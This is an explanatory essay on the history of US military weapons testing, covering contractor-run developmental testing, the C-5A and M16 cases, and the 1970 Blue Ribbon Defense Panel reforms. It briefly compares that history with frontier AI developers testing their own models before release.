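# Contractor-run weapons testing, the creation of the Pentagon's independent test director, and the case of frontier AI

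## What do developmental and operational tests show, and who runs them?

The United States Department of Defense tests a new weapon in two ways before buying it in quantity. In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the government office in charge of development look for faults and check the weapon against its technical specification. In operational testing, typical service members use it in the field under realistic combat conditions. From the late 1950s, the military put many weapons into production based largely on test results from the firms and commands that had built them. Reformers later took operational testing away from the builders, and in 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian outside the services, to oversee it. The Pentagon again has to decide how far to trust a builder's tests, because it now buys artificial intelligence models whose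 developers do much of the safety testing themselves.

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) distinguishes developmental from operational testing. The panel was a commission that reviewed the whole Defense Department for the President. Contractors and the department's development agencies routinely did developmental testing, which the report calls "functional" or "engineering" testing, to learn whether a product met the design and performance specifications in its contract. Operational testing was meant to show whether the product could do its job where it would be used, usually in combat. It therefore also involved the other equipment the product had to work with, the tactics, the organization of the unit, and "the human skills and frailties of the eventual users".

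The staff also argued that an operational test has to match the conditions a weapon will probably meet when it enters service, because the enemy changes during the years of development. The original requirements may be out of date by then. The staff called a system that works perfectly but can't cope with the current threat "worse than useless". They worried that officials were increasingly taking functional results as proof that a weapon would work in war.

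### A radar that passes and then fails

Suppose that in 1970 the Army orders a mobile air-defense radar. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The contract requires it to detect a fighter-sized aircraft at 100 kilometers, run an average of 200 hours between breakdowns, and be ready within 30 minutes of the truck stopping. Company engineers test it on the manufacturer's range, in clear weather, against a single drone on a known course. The radar detects the drone at 108 kilometers and averages 230 hours between breakdowns, and the engineers set it up in 22 minutes. It has met every requirement in its specification without any cheating.

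An operational test might give the same radar to a battery of conscripts with six weeks' training, on their third night without proper sleep. Four aircraft come in low behind a ridge while a fifth jams the radar, filling the screen with false returns. The engineers would have changed frequency and picked out the real aircraft. The conscripts, who have seen jamming once, in a classroom, call out tracks that don't exist, and the missile crew next to them aims the wrong way. Toward dawn a power supply fails. A company technician could swap it in 20 minutes, but the repair manual requires test equipment that the battery doesn't own, and the radar is down for nine hours.

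The jamming exposed a problem of *effectiveness*, which is whether the system accomplishes its mission, while the power supply exposed a problem of *suitability*, which is whether a unit can keep the system available, maintained and supported in the field. *An Introduction to Operational Testing and AFOTEC* (Benson, 1991), a primer from the Air Force's operational test center, makes much the same distinction.

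*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that currently governs such tests, defines suitability broadly, from reliability and safety to manpower, training and documentation, so the unusable repair manual counts against the radar. It defines effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. The testers are therefore trying to measure how the battery performs with its radar, and putting an engineer at the console, however honest, changes what they measure. Benson accordingly described an initial operational test as work for typical operators and maintainers, whereas a developmental test might use test pilots and contractor technicians.

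A system can also fail a developmental test and still do well in an operational one. A radar that detects aircraft at 92 kilometers has failed its specification, but the crew may never notice if the missiles it guides reach only 40. Field tests are also often a poor way to find out why something broke. When a test involves five aircraft, a tired crew and a jammer, it's hard to tell which of them caused a miss. A less realistic test, with one drone on a known course in clear weather, makes it easier for an engineer to find a fault in the receiver.

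### From design to full production

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programs. Its major programs are expected to take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Most of the big programs are *major defense acquisition programs*, whose cost exceeds thresholds set in law. They go through a sequence of stages, with decision points called milestones at which a senior official decides whether the program can proceed.

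| Stage | What happens | Where testing falls |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of options, up to Milestone A | Officials compare ways of meeting a military need | Little or no hardware to test |
| Technology maturation, up to Milestone B | Firms build prototypes and a preliminary design | Early developmental tests; early operational assessments, often from documents and models |
| Engineering and manufacturing development, up to Milestone C | The contractor completes the design and builds the system | Most developmental testing; operational assessments on pre-production articles |
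| Low-rate initial production | The factory makes a small first run | Initial operational test and evaluation |
| Full-rate production and use | The factory builds in quantity and units receive the weapon | Follow-on operational tests of fixes, upgrades and new threats |

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, place most developmental testing in the third of those stages and describe operational testing as the most operationally relevant form. Live-fire testing, a separate category, covers what happens when a combat-ready system is hit or hits a target.

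Low-rate initial production exists partly because a fair field test needs weapons made the way the production weapons will be made, which requires starting the factory. The department therefore buys a few first. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's school for its buyers, includes providing test articles in its definition of the small run. The run also serves to finish working out the manufacturing process, set up a production base and let output rise in an orderly way. If the invented radar fails its field test at this point, the Army has perhaps a dozen sets to repair, instead of the 600 it might have after full production.

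Federal law bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing (10 U.S.C. § 4171). An assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count. For major programs, the Director decides how many units the testers need, which keeps a program from weakening its own test by supplying too few.

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff noted a weakness in this arrangement in 1970. By the time there are enough realistic articles to test, the design is nearly fixed and much of the money is spent, so the results come too late to change much. The staff proposed starting operational evaluation early, with analysis and component tests, and continuing it through the weapon's life. The early assessments in the table follow that approach. Even so, some production always comes before the final evaluation. Starting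 production before development and testing are finished is called *concurrency*, and a low-rate run is a small, deliberate amount of it. DAU's questions for cost analysts at this stage include how many systems to buy before testing is complete.

Some programs use a shorter route called the *middle tier of acquisition*, which is for prototypes and rapid fielding. It is intended to take no more than five years and is exempt from many rules for major programs. In 2026, GAO counted 23 of the most expensive programs on this route, worth at least $49 billion. These programs hold an operational demonstration instead of the full sequence of tests. Under the 2024 instruction, if a weapon is going straight into use, testers are to plan that demonstration as if it were an initial operational test.

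The stages also overlap. In *integrated testing*, contractor, developmental and operational testers plan shared events so that each can use the data for its own evaluation. For instance, the radar's detection range against a lone drone hardly depends on who operates it, so repeating the measurement with conscripts would waste a week. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), sharing helps testers catch design faults earlier and can make the dedicated operational test at the end smaller.

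### The parties and what they stand to gain

The *system contractor*, the company that develops or produces the weapon, usually has the most to gain from a long production run. A bad test result late in the program can shorten that run or end it. The company still has good reason to test hard early on, because a fault costs less to fix on a workbench than on an assembly line. Its incentive to look for faults probably weakens as the production decision approaches.

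The program manager is responsible for developing, producing and sustaining the weapon, and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. The U.S. Code requires the program to pay for the required operational tests out of its own funds, so the manager pays for a test whose best outcome is permission to continue. In 2000, GAO's *Best Practices* compared weapon programs with leading commercial firms and found that testing was more constructive at the firms, because it removed unknowns while they were still cheap to remove. In weapon programs, test results often fed directly into funding decisions, and a program could lose support because of them. GAO's auditors thought this set managers and testers against each other. If they were right, even an honest manager may have good reason to prefer to learn less, or to learn it later.

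The Army, Navy, Air Force and the other services have mixed motives. A service wants the weapon and its budget. In 2008 GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* described services that overpromised what their programs would do, and underestimated the cost, to get the programs funded and keep them funded. Realistic tests show where a weapon falls short of those promises. But a service's commanders also know that their own people will go to war with the weapon.

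Each military department has an *operational test agency*, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command or the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, that is separate from the commands that develop, buy and use weapons. The agency reports directly to the head of its service, has no production schedule to protect, and benefits when its findings hold up in combat. But it is still part of a service that may badly want the weapon. Benson called the units in the field the Air Force center's "ultimate and most important customers", but noted that the more immediate customers are often the officials making acquisition decisions.

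The Director works in the office of the Secretary of Defense, above the services, and has no weapon to sell. The Director has an incentive to be cautious, because approving a weapon that later fails will look foolish, while another six months of testing sets back somebody else's program. Program offices often blame their delays on problems found in testing. GAO disagreed in 2025, comparing testing to the canary in the coal mine because it reveals where programs' optimistic initial assumptions were wrong. That explains much of the delay, but not whether any particular test was worth the time it took.

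Congress funds weapons but can't inspect them itself, so it benefits from information that the services don't control. Some members also have a reason to hope for good test results, because the weapons are built in their districts.

### Who runs the test, who judges the data, who hears the result

A test's independence depends at least on who runs it, who decides which measurements to trust, and who receives the report. A test can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. For example, a contractor may run a test on its own range while a government agency decides which measurements to trust. Or an agency may run a careful field trial but send the report to only one general, who files it away.

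The contractor and the program office run most developmental testing, and the program office does much of the evaluation, with oversight from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The service's operational test agency runs the operational tests of major programs, and the law largely bars the contractor's employees from taking part. If the agency wants to reuse data from integrated testing, the Department of Defense instruction requires it to set up a formal scoring process before collection starts, with criteria for which data count. The Director then separately judges whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts in 2025 had left the Director's office with less capacity for oversight.

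The Director sends identical reports to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees, and the Secretary may attach comments. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the department was ending the public versions.

Frontier AI models raise the same three questions. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It can write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks using other programs. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before releasing a model, the developer normally carries out a *self-assessment*, meaning its own tests of the model's capabilities and safety. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Others check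 whether the model refuses harmful requests or deceives its users. The developer usually publishes the results in a report called a system card. Outside testers sometimes take part, but where they don't, the same company runs the tests, judges the data and decides how much to tell its customers about the results.

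## How did contractors come to carry responsibility for testing in the 1950s and 1960s?

In the early 1950s the US Air Force had a large test organization independent of both the manufacturers and the officers who bought from them. General Henry "Hap" Arnold had ordered a proving ground for aircraft and armament at Eglin, Florida, in 1941. In 1948 it became the Air Proving Ground Command, one of the service's major commands, which reported directly to the Chief of Staff. According to Benson, it grew to 12,000 people and owned almost every type of aircraft and missile in the inventory. Its crews tested new weapons in simulated combat and helped work out tactics for them.

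The command's weakness was that it tested weapons late. By 1956, Air Force regulations divided testing into eight phases. The first six covered engineering, compliance with the contract and whether the equipment functioned. The Proving Ground tested the weapon in phase seven, and the commands that would use it tried it in their own units in phase eight. By phase seven, the factory was usually already producing the weapon. The late tests could help crews use it, but they seemed to add little to the decision to buy it, so the command looked expensive and not very useful. *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation, 1941-1973*, a short history from the service's present test center, attributes this poor reputation to the timing. The center inherited the command's job, so it has some reason to defend the command, but the order of the phases supports its argument.

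In 1957, facing large budget cuts, the Air Force took away the Proving Ground's status as a major command and folded the rest into the command that developed new weapons. The official explanation was that missiles were replacing bullets and that production couldn't wait for operational tests. The developers had also embraced concurrency to get complex weapons into the field sooner, and a separate tester who needed time with a finished weapon didn't fit easily into that plan.

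### Three categories of test

The Air Force then replaced the eight phases with three categories. The contractor did most of the Category I testing. The developing command tested the weapon with the contractor in Category II, and the using commands, which would operate the weapon, ran Category III. Benson counts the first two categories as developmental testing and compares the third with the follow-on tests that now come after production starts. He thought the using commands did some highly professional work, but usually far too late to affect the design. Their findings led to expensive retrofits or left crews to work around the faults.

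The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, also closed the office that had dealt with the Proving Ground. Nobody there had the job of arguing for operational tests until 1965, when a brigadier general took over a new office. Benson still considered the Air Force's testing the most formal and structured of the four services'.

Military officers still decided whether to buy a weapon, and the company that built it had no formal right to approve it. But by the time officers decided, most of the people who had seen the weapon perform had either built it or managed its development.

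### One contract for the whole program

Robert Charles went further, for reasons that had more to do with price than with testing. He had spent 18 years at McDonnell Aircraft, rising to executive vice president, before becoming the assistant secretary of the Air Force in charge of procurement in 1963. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), an official Pentagon history, recounts his objection to the way weapons were bought, which he called "buying icebergs on the installment plan". Companies competed hard for a development contract, typically about a fifth of a program's cost, by promising high performance at a low price, and they faced no serious penalty for missing either. When production approached, the winner had so much knowledge and equipment that the Air Force could hardly switch to another firm, so it had to negotiate the much larger production contract with a single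 supplier.

Charles's answer was Total Package Procurement, which made companies compete for development, production and as much support as possible all at once. The Air Force would describe what an aircraft had to do and mostly leave its design to the bidders. Each bidder had to commit to a price, a delivery schedule and performance figures for the whole package, and the winner's promises became the minimum requirements of its contract. Since the company would have to build the production aircraft at a price it had already agreed, Charles expected it to design one that was cheap to make and easy to maintain.

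Charles also needed a way to hold the company to promises about an aircraft that didn't exist yet. Under an ordinary contract, the government lost most of its recourse once it had inspected and accepted an item. The U.S. Air Force's *Total Package Procurement Concept* (1966), which Charles commissioned from a participant in the first such purchase, describes a clause that extended the period for finding faults into normal use. If a fault appeared, the Air Force could order a full or partial repair, or keep the faulty item and pay less.

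According to the 1966 paper, these repairs were an allowable cost but didn't raise the target price or the ceiling. The government therefore shared the cost until the total reached the ceiling, and the company paid everything above it. Poole writes that the contractor had to make the repairs at its own expense, but the 1966 paper is more specific and probably more reliable.

In return, the Air Force supervised less. The Logistics Management Institute's *Total Package Procurement Concept, Synthesis of Findings* (1967), a largely favorable study done for the Pentagon, calls this policy "disengagement". Officials gave up their power to approve subcontractors and dropped the preliminary and final design reviews. The thinking was that a company could blame the government for any design an official had approved. Even the plan for development tests, including their timing and hardware, followed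 the contractor's proposal for the cheapest program that would produce the data the Air Force wanted.

Government testing continued. The first contract under the scheme provided for tests by both the Air Force's developing command and the company. But the government relied much more than before on the company's promise and its financial incentives to keep it.

### The C-5A

That first contract was for the C-5A Galaxy, a jet transport with four times the cargo volume of the Air Force's C-141. Boeing bid $330 million more than Lockheed, but the evaluation board preferred Boeing's design because it thought Lockheed's aircraft couldn't take off and land in the required distances. Lockheed responded by enlarging the wing, which made the aircraft heavier, and won in September 1965 with the lowest price. General Electric won the engine contract.

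Lockheed's target price was $1.945 billion for 115 aircraft. Five were for development and testing, 53 made up a first production run called run A, and the Air Force had an option on another 57, called run B. The price included a profit of 10 percent. If costs ran over, the Air Force and Lockheed would share the excess up to a ceiling of 130 percent of the target cost, and Lockheed would pay the rest. (The 1966 paper gives Lockheed's share of an overrun as 30 percent. Poole gives 15, with provision for raising it to 30.)

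The performance guarantees filled 14 single-spaced pages. The aircraft had to carry 112,600 pounds for 5,500 nautical miles. Lockheed had to demonstrate 85 percent reliability on three aircraft over 1,080 hours of flight tests. It would owe $12,000 for each day that each of the first 16 aircraft was late. Charles vowed to sue the company if it broke the contract.

By early 1967, the Air Force could see that the design was too heavy and needed too much runway. It formally warned Lockheed that it might terminate the contract. Lockheed promised 110 design changes, but the prototype was still about 12,000 pounds overweight. Lockheed's engineers wanted General Electric to raise the thrust of each engine from 41,000 to 45,000 pounds. Charles and his superiors refused, because they wanted to show that the Air Force would enforce a contract as written. So Lockheed saved weight by chemically thinning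 structural parts, including parts of the wings. A few years later, the wings cracked and needed expensive modifications. Boeing had a similar weight problem with its 747 airliner and asked its supplier for more powerful engines. The new engines had some early faults, which the supplier fixed quickly and cheaply.

The C-5A first flew in June 1968 and met or exceeded nearly all its performance requirements, though its landing distance was 200 to 250 feet too long. Charles calculated that it had achieved 101 percent of what the Air Force originally asked for, compared with 87 percent for the much-praised C-141. Like the hypothetical radar, it could meet a demanding specification and still have a serious weakness. An independent operational test might easily have missed that weakness too, because the cracks took years to appear and field trials usually don't last that long. Long-term structural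 tests would have had a better chance of finding it. Refusing the bigger engines for the sake of the contract was the clearer mistake.

### The overrun and the repricing formula

In September 1968 Lockheed estimated that development and run A, which together covered 58 aircraft, would cost $1.057 billion more than the target. The target cost was about $1.28 billion after subtracting the 10 percent profit included in the contract prices, so the estimated overrun was around 83 percent. In November a Pentagon cost official, Ernest Fitzgerald, told a Senate subcommittee that the whole program might run about $2 billion over.

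Lockheed should have lost heavily on the overrun above the ceiling, but bidders had worried about such losses during the competition. One executive suggested capping the possible loss at $150 million, which was already more than half of the competitors' average net worth. Air Force lawyers instead wrote a formula that would raise the price of run B if development and run A went over the ceiling. The 1966 paper describes the adjustment as limited and says it wouldn't let a company "get well", the industry's term for recovering early losses on later work.

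The calculation below applies the formula to the contract's original prices and the 1968 estimate. It leaves out inflation adjustments and assumes the Air Force buys all of run B.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of development and run A, as a share of target cost | 183 percent |
| Subtract the 130 percent ceiling | 53 points |
| Multiply by 2 (the factor was 1.5 for overruns that stayed below 140.5 percent) | 105 percent, before rounding |
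| Raise run B's target cost by that percentage | From $489 million to about $1 billion |
| Set run B's new ceiling at 130 percent of its new target cost | From $636 million to about $1.3 billion |

At that level of overrun, each additional dollar Lockheed spent on run A raised the ceiling on run B by about a dollar. The company could therefore lose a dollar on the early aircraft and hope to recover most or all of it on the later ones. Poole thinks officials didn't fully appreciate this danger when they signed. He calls it a possible reverse incentive, but he doesn't show that Lockheed drove up its costs on purpose.

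The formula also made it harder for the government to stop the program. Lockheed said it couldn't finish run A unless the government went ahead with run B. In January 1969, the Secretary of the Air Force warned that stopping would leave the service with 58 aircraft in various stages of completion. The Pentagon exercised the option but ordered only 23 aircraft at first. Charles never got to make his case, and the Air Force eventually cut its planned purchase from 200 aircraft to 80.

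### Can a binding contract replace an independent tester?

A company that knows it will have to pay for every fault in its product has a strong reason to test thoroughly and honestly, and the government could then save the cost of duplicating the work. This theory is reasonable, and something like it works for many commercial products. The C-5A is a fairly good test of it, because officials at the time considered its contract the toughest anyone had signed.

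The theory still depends on somebody finding the faults. Even the U.S. Air Force paper advocating the scheme concedes that promises about operational performance are "of little value in the absence of adequate testing". The Logistics Management Institute found that contractors disliked having to report potential deficiencies in undelivered items and considered the requirement interference in their management. Yet the contractor would often be the first to know of such a fault.

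The government can also penalize a contractor only for what someone thought to write into the contract. Glennan (1966) warned about this in *Innovation and Product Quality Under the Total Package Procurement Concept*, a RAND Corporation study, two years before the C-5A flew. He expected a contractor to try to build the cheapest system that met the specification unless the government made clear what extra performance was worth, although a company that wanted future orders would also have a reputation to protect. He thought total package procurement was riskiest where needs were uncertain or urgent, the technology was unproved, or the measures of effectiveness were vague and qualitative. Field tests with ordinary users are also likely to be most informative in those cases.

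The penalty also has to be believable. Four firms told the Logistics Management Institute that they had added 1 to 3 percent to their prices to cover possible repairs, but two of them then gave up virtually all of it under competitive pressure. So the competition that was supposed to discipline the companies also took away the money they had set aside for mistakes. Robert Frosch, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told a Pentagon conference in 1967 that on some recent contracts a company's best move would have been to default. The government wanted the weapons too badly to let that happen. A threat to ruin the only supplier of something the military needs isn't very credible.

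Defenders of the scheme had reasonable arguments. The Vietnam War flooded Lockheed's suppliers with urgent orders while airlines were also buying jets, and inflation was higher than anyone had planned for. In 1967 Charles could point out that the C-5A had needed only a twelfth as many changes as the C-141 at the same stage. The Maverick missile, which was mostly an extension of proven technology, met expectations under the same kind of contract. The C-5A also did its job in October 1973, when it carried much of the American airlift to Israel, which outperformed the Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria.

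Poole accepts that circumstances hurt the C-5A but mainly blames the concept, because companies couldn't estimate the cost of complex projects accurately enough. Most programs that used it had delays, performance problems and overruns as large as those under the older contracts. He also suspects that the Air Force could have caught the C-5A's overrun earlier if the fixed price hadn't discouraged it from examining Lockheed's finances. The strongest evidence against the theory seems to be that officials treated the contract as a reason to look less closely and then couldn't enforce it when they needed to.

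### Twenty-two weapons in Southeast Asia

Defense Department studies sampled 22 weapon systems that the military sent to Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1970. Benson reports that all but one had deficiencies in combat, and only three had gone through operational testing before the decision to produce them. The test center's *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation, 1941-1973* calls the deficiencies "severe", a word Benson doesn't use. Findings like these strengthened the case for separate service test agencies, which the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel recommended in 1970.

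The numbers can't show that operational testing prevents failures. Only one of the 22 weapons had no deficiencies, so at least two of the three that had been through operational testing had them. Even if the one without deficiencies was among those three, that could easily be luck, since the chance of it would be 3 in 22, or about 14 percent, if testing made no difference. Neither history explains how the studies chose the 22, and a sample of weapons that people were already complaining about would look bad under any system. Combat also tends to expose some fault in almost everything. Vietnam's heat and humidity were hard on equipment, and electronic warfare there changed quickly.

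The sample better supports the narrower claim that 21 of these weapons reached combat with deficiencies despite whatever testing they had received. If the sample was at all typical, the military was also making most of its production decisions without having seen ordinary troops use the weapon.

### The M16 rifle

Contractors weren't responsible for all of these failures. The M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam largely because of decisions the government made after the original design was finished.

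Eugene Stoner, chief engineer at Armalite, had favored a commercial powder with stick-shaped grains for the rifle's ammunition. In 1963, engineers at the Army's Frankford Arsenal found that this powder couldn't consistently reach the advertised muzzle velocity without exceeding the pressure at which cartridge cases began to fail. The Air Force refused to accept a lower velocity. Colonel Harold Yount, who chaired the committee that managed the purchase for the services, waived the pressure limit for one order of a million rounds loaded with stick powder. He also let other manufacturers offer cartridges with powders of their choice.

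Colt, which manufactured the M16, tested its first production rifles in March 1964. They fired faster than the contract allowed when used with powders other than stick powder. Frankford had tried several powders without particular trouble, and it recommended ball powder, which the Army already used in its older rifle cartridge. Yount then gave Colt a waiver on the rate of fire and sent the million stick-powder rounds to the area around Colt's plant for use in testing. A government committee had thus arranged for Colt to test its rifles with stick powder, although most of the ammunition that went to the troops contained other powders.

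In November 1965 an Army experimentation center in California reported a link between malfunctions and the type of powder. Colt's own tests also suggested that the ammunition was a cause. The next month General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for 179,000 more M16s as soon as possible. Colt's fix, a heavier buffer that absorbed more recoil and slowed the rate of fire, didn't enter production until December 1966. By then more than 45,000 troops in Vietnam had the rifle. Inspectors there found that many soldiers had never learned to maintain it and others had no cleaning rods or lubricant. One Marine wrote home that only 19 of the 72 men who went out had come back, and that nearly all the dead lay beside rifles they had been trying to fix.

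A House subcommittee sent a retired Army colonel to interview more than 250 soldiers and Marines. About half had experienced serious malfunctions with the rifle, mostly failures to eject a spent cartridge case. In October 1967 the subcommittee mainly blamed the ball powder and wrote that the officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

The subcommittee also asked for independent tests. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Defense Department agency outside the services, arranged a trial in the Panama Canal Zone with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research organization. For 15 days, 522 Marines fired M16s with both kinds of powder. Only some of the rifles had chrome-plated chambers, which resist corrosion. The group reported in February 1968 that the chromed rifles had fewer extraction failures, as expected. Unexpectedly, the rifles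 worked more reliably with ball powder than with stick powder.

All the rifles in Panama had the new buffer, so the trial couldn't show how the original rifle behaved with the ammunition that most troops received, and its result doesn't clear the officials who had approved the ball powder. The trial did show that the military could learn something useful in 15 days by testing a rifle and its ammunition with several hundred ordinary Marines in a hot, wet place. Nobody had run such a test before Westmoreland's order, more than two years earlier.

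## What did the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel change after 1970?

The Panama rifle trial followed a request that Congress made long after troops had the rifle. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which arranged the trial, was not regularly responsible for testing weapons and usually needed several months to organize a study after someone reported a serious problem. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird appointed the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel to study how the whole department was organized and managed. The panel chose to examine operational testing as part of that study.

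Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired the panel, wrote in his covering letter to the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) that Nixon had chosen members who mostly didn't know the Defense Department, to get a fresh look at it. The members, who had one year to do their work, included an economist, a labor leader, and the heads of TRW and Teledyne Ryan Aeronautical, two companies that sold to the military.

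The panel and its staff wrote separate reports, which later accounts sometimes treat as one. A task group from the research staff wrote the report on operational testing, and the department printed it as an appendix. The preface says the panel didn't necessarily endorse the report's conclusions. Seven people from the military services did much of the research, but the group's leader, Lawrence Starkey, didn't ask them to agree on the findings. He thought that would be unfair, since the services often disagreed about testing.

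### How the staff studied testing

Others had seen a problem before Starkey's group did. In August 1969 some of the President's science advisers told the Secretary of Defense that adequate testing would have exposed most of the country's past failures to prepare for its wars. They wanted a test office on the Secretary's staff with a substantial budget, because inside a service, tests competed with new equipment for money. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff took such opinions as a reason to do the study, but wrote that they began it without assuming that testing needed an overhaul.

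The panel prepared case histories of tests and development programs and interviewed more than 60 military and civilian specialists. These specialists were hard to find because many people with experience of operational testing had moved to other work. The panel also compared the Defense Department with General Motors, Pan American and American Airlines.

General Motors' testing was a limited guide for the Defense Department, because the company made its products while the department bought them. A car combined parts that engineers already understood, so the company did little testing of whole vehicles before production. It then tested each new model extensively, with both average and trained drivers. Corporate headquarters also ran tests, instead of leaving them all to the divisions that built the cars. The staff thought the Pentagon should do more of this.

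The airlines were a closer match, and they adjusted their testing to the risk. An airline would order a larger or smaller version of a familiar aircraft before production started, then use tests to confirm the manufacturer's guarantees. It would install a new baggage system in a few places before buying it for the whole network. For something radically new, such as a supersonic transport, it would not commit irrevocably until operational tests of a prototype had succeeded. The military took bigger technical risks than the airlines were allowed to, yet its operational tests had much less chance to influence early production. An enemy's progress can justify accepting more risk, but realistic tests remain just as useful.

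### What the staff found

Officials increasingly relied on functional test results partly because they had little other useful evidence. During the 1960s, the Secretary's office had come to rely mainly on analytical studies to choose between the conflicting claims made for competing programs, but those studies were very sensitive to their initial assumptions. Useful field data often didn't exist, and where they did, testers had seldom controlled conditions well enough to compare weapons.

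Nobody in the Secretary's office was responsible for fixing this. A testing office had existed since 1966, but it had only five officers and two clerks and sat in a lower level of the directorate that oversaw weapons development. None of the service personnel the staff interviewed reported getting help from it, and some service test agencies hadn't known it existed. In April 1968 the Deputy Secretary, Paul Nitze, had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to consider a small joint test agency. A month later the Chiefs replied that they didn't need one. They were also closing Joint Task Force Two, which had spent about $80 million studying low-altitude flight and had produced very little, although the staff thought it was probably about to produce useful results.

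No one could find out how much the department spent on operational testing. The Air Force's budget request for 1971 had no specific provision for it. Program managers sometimes set money aside, but others could divert it, and it was often gone by the time of the test. Comptrollers opposed a separate budget line because it would make it harder for them to move money in an emergency. The staff agreed with that objection but still recommended a separate line.

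The services resisted outside testing most strongly when the results might affect which service got a job. This rivalry could lead to conflicting conclusions even if no contractor distorted anything. In 1961 and 1962 the Army tested new ways to move and support its troops by air. The Air Force saw this as a threat to its role, ran separate tests, and got markedly different results. Later joint exercises produced few measurements, so the services relied on the judgment of experienced officers, who still disagreed.

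The staff concluded that operational testing worked best when the testers reported directly to the head of their service and belonged to neither the developer nor the user. Only the Navy had a permanent test organization like that, and its results were mixed because its testers relied heavily on officers' opinions and produced less hard data than analysts wanted. The Army's most innovative work came from a field experimentation command that was also separate from the developer and the user, but the command had become so preoccupied with instruments and simulation that its tests lost realism.

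### What the panel itself endorsed

*The Original Director for Test and Evaluation* (Hutchison, 2014), written by a Pentagon official who later helped run developmental testing, quotes the panel's verdict at length. The panel considered functional testing "well understood and faithfully executed" and not a major problem, but it called operational testing "too infrequent, poorly designed and executed, and generally inadequate." The panel therefore objected mostly to how officials used builders' results, and it didn't accuse contractors of reporting false ones.

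The panel may have judged functional testing too favorably. GAO's *The Importance of Testing and Evaluation in the Acquisition Process*, a 1972 review of 13 weapon systems worth more than $46 billion, reported that engineering tests were often unfinished when production began. Some test reports also left out the tests' limitations and made the weapon look more successful than it had been.

The F-111 is an example of a different failure. Engineering tests in late 1964 and early 1965 showed that its engines stalled at high altitudes and speeds. Officials knew about the available results but still approved production in 1965, and the complete fix came too late for the first 141 aircraft. They already had the warning that an independent tester could have given them.

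The panel and the staff proposed different organizations. The staff wanted an operational testing group that reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, with a civilian head, up to about 40 professionals, and its own budget. The group would decide which questions the services' tests most needed to answer, review the test plans, and get the results to decision-makers, but it wouldn't run the tests itself. The panel proposed a new Deputy Secretary for Evaluation, with an assistant secretary for testing, and a Defense Test Agency that would monitor all the department's tests and conduct some itself. The staff only suggested considering such an agency.

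These plans could have been combined, since the staff expected its group to move under a Deputy Secretary for Evaluation if the department created one. The panel and the staff also agreed that people who evaluate a weapon shouldn't work for those who develop it.

### Could realistic tests come before the decision to buy?

The most expensive decision was whether to start production of a major system. The staff thought it "improbable" that operational testers could finish in time to recommend for or against production, because realistic test articles arrived so late.

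Later results could still be valuable. If early production aircraft did badly in the field, the Secretary could buy fewer of them and more of something else. Tests of weapons already in service could show whether the military needed a replacement and help commanders work out better tactics. The staff also wrote that if the department reduced concurrency and built true prototypes for operational tests, those tests could play a major part in the production decision.

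David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, was pushing a rule of "fly before you buy" before the panel reported. In May 1970, he told the services to prove a weapon's hardware and design before starting procurement, and he steered them away from Total Package Procurement, the scheme used for the C-5A contract.

He then signed three memoranda on testing in 1971. In February he gave each service until the end of June to put operational testing in an organization "separate and distinct from the developing command" that would report to the service's chief. In April he required independent advice on test results when senior officials met to consider a major weapon for production. In August he required every new weapon to go through an initial phase of operational testing before its first major production decision, or as early as practical if the program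 was too far along.

A 1973 directive, reprinted in the Defense Science Board's *Report of Task Force on Test and Evaluation* (1974), made these orders permanent policy. It let testers use representative prototypes if waiting for production models would cause unacceptable delay or cost. Because ships took so long to build, the Navy could order more ships of a class before finishing the first one, but it had to test their combat systems on land if those systems were complex enough. Only the Secretary of Defense could waive the planned tests for a major program. An earlier Army policy had required engineering tests to be finished before production, but GAO found that most, if not all, of the Army's recent major weapons had entered production through exceptions to it.

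If a company built prototypes and waited for a successful operational test before starting production models, its workers and suppliers might have little to do in the meantime. The Defense Science Board's task force, which studied 18 weapon systems, found that such a gap had lasted about two years on one program. It recommended an early, limited production run where this didn't require a very large commitment of money, much like the low-rate initial production that major programs use now. Several of its members were executives of companies that sold to the military and had an obvious interest in keeping factories busy, but their argument wasn't only about company profits, because the gap also left the government without production models to test.

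### What Congress required in 1971

Congress was also losing patience with individual programs. It had refused to fund production of the Maverick missile until development and testing were further along, and in October 1970 it withheld $283 million for the F-111 until the Secretary certified that the aircraft had passed a full program of structural tests.

Public Law 92-156 was enacted in November 1971. GAO wrote a few months later that it required the Defense Department, starting in 1973, to report to Congress each year on the operational testing of every weapon for which it requested procurement money. The Air Force test center's *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation, 1941-1973* describes the law more broadly, as a requirement to submit operational test results before procuring new systems, but GAO's description is probably more accurate.

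The department's report gave members of Congress a regular chance to see a weapon's test record while deciding whether to pay for it. They could still fund a weapon that had tested badly or had barely been tested. And because the department wrote the report, Congress still depended on the buyer's account of the evidence.

### The service test agencies

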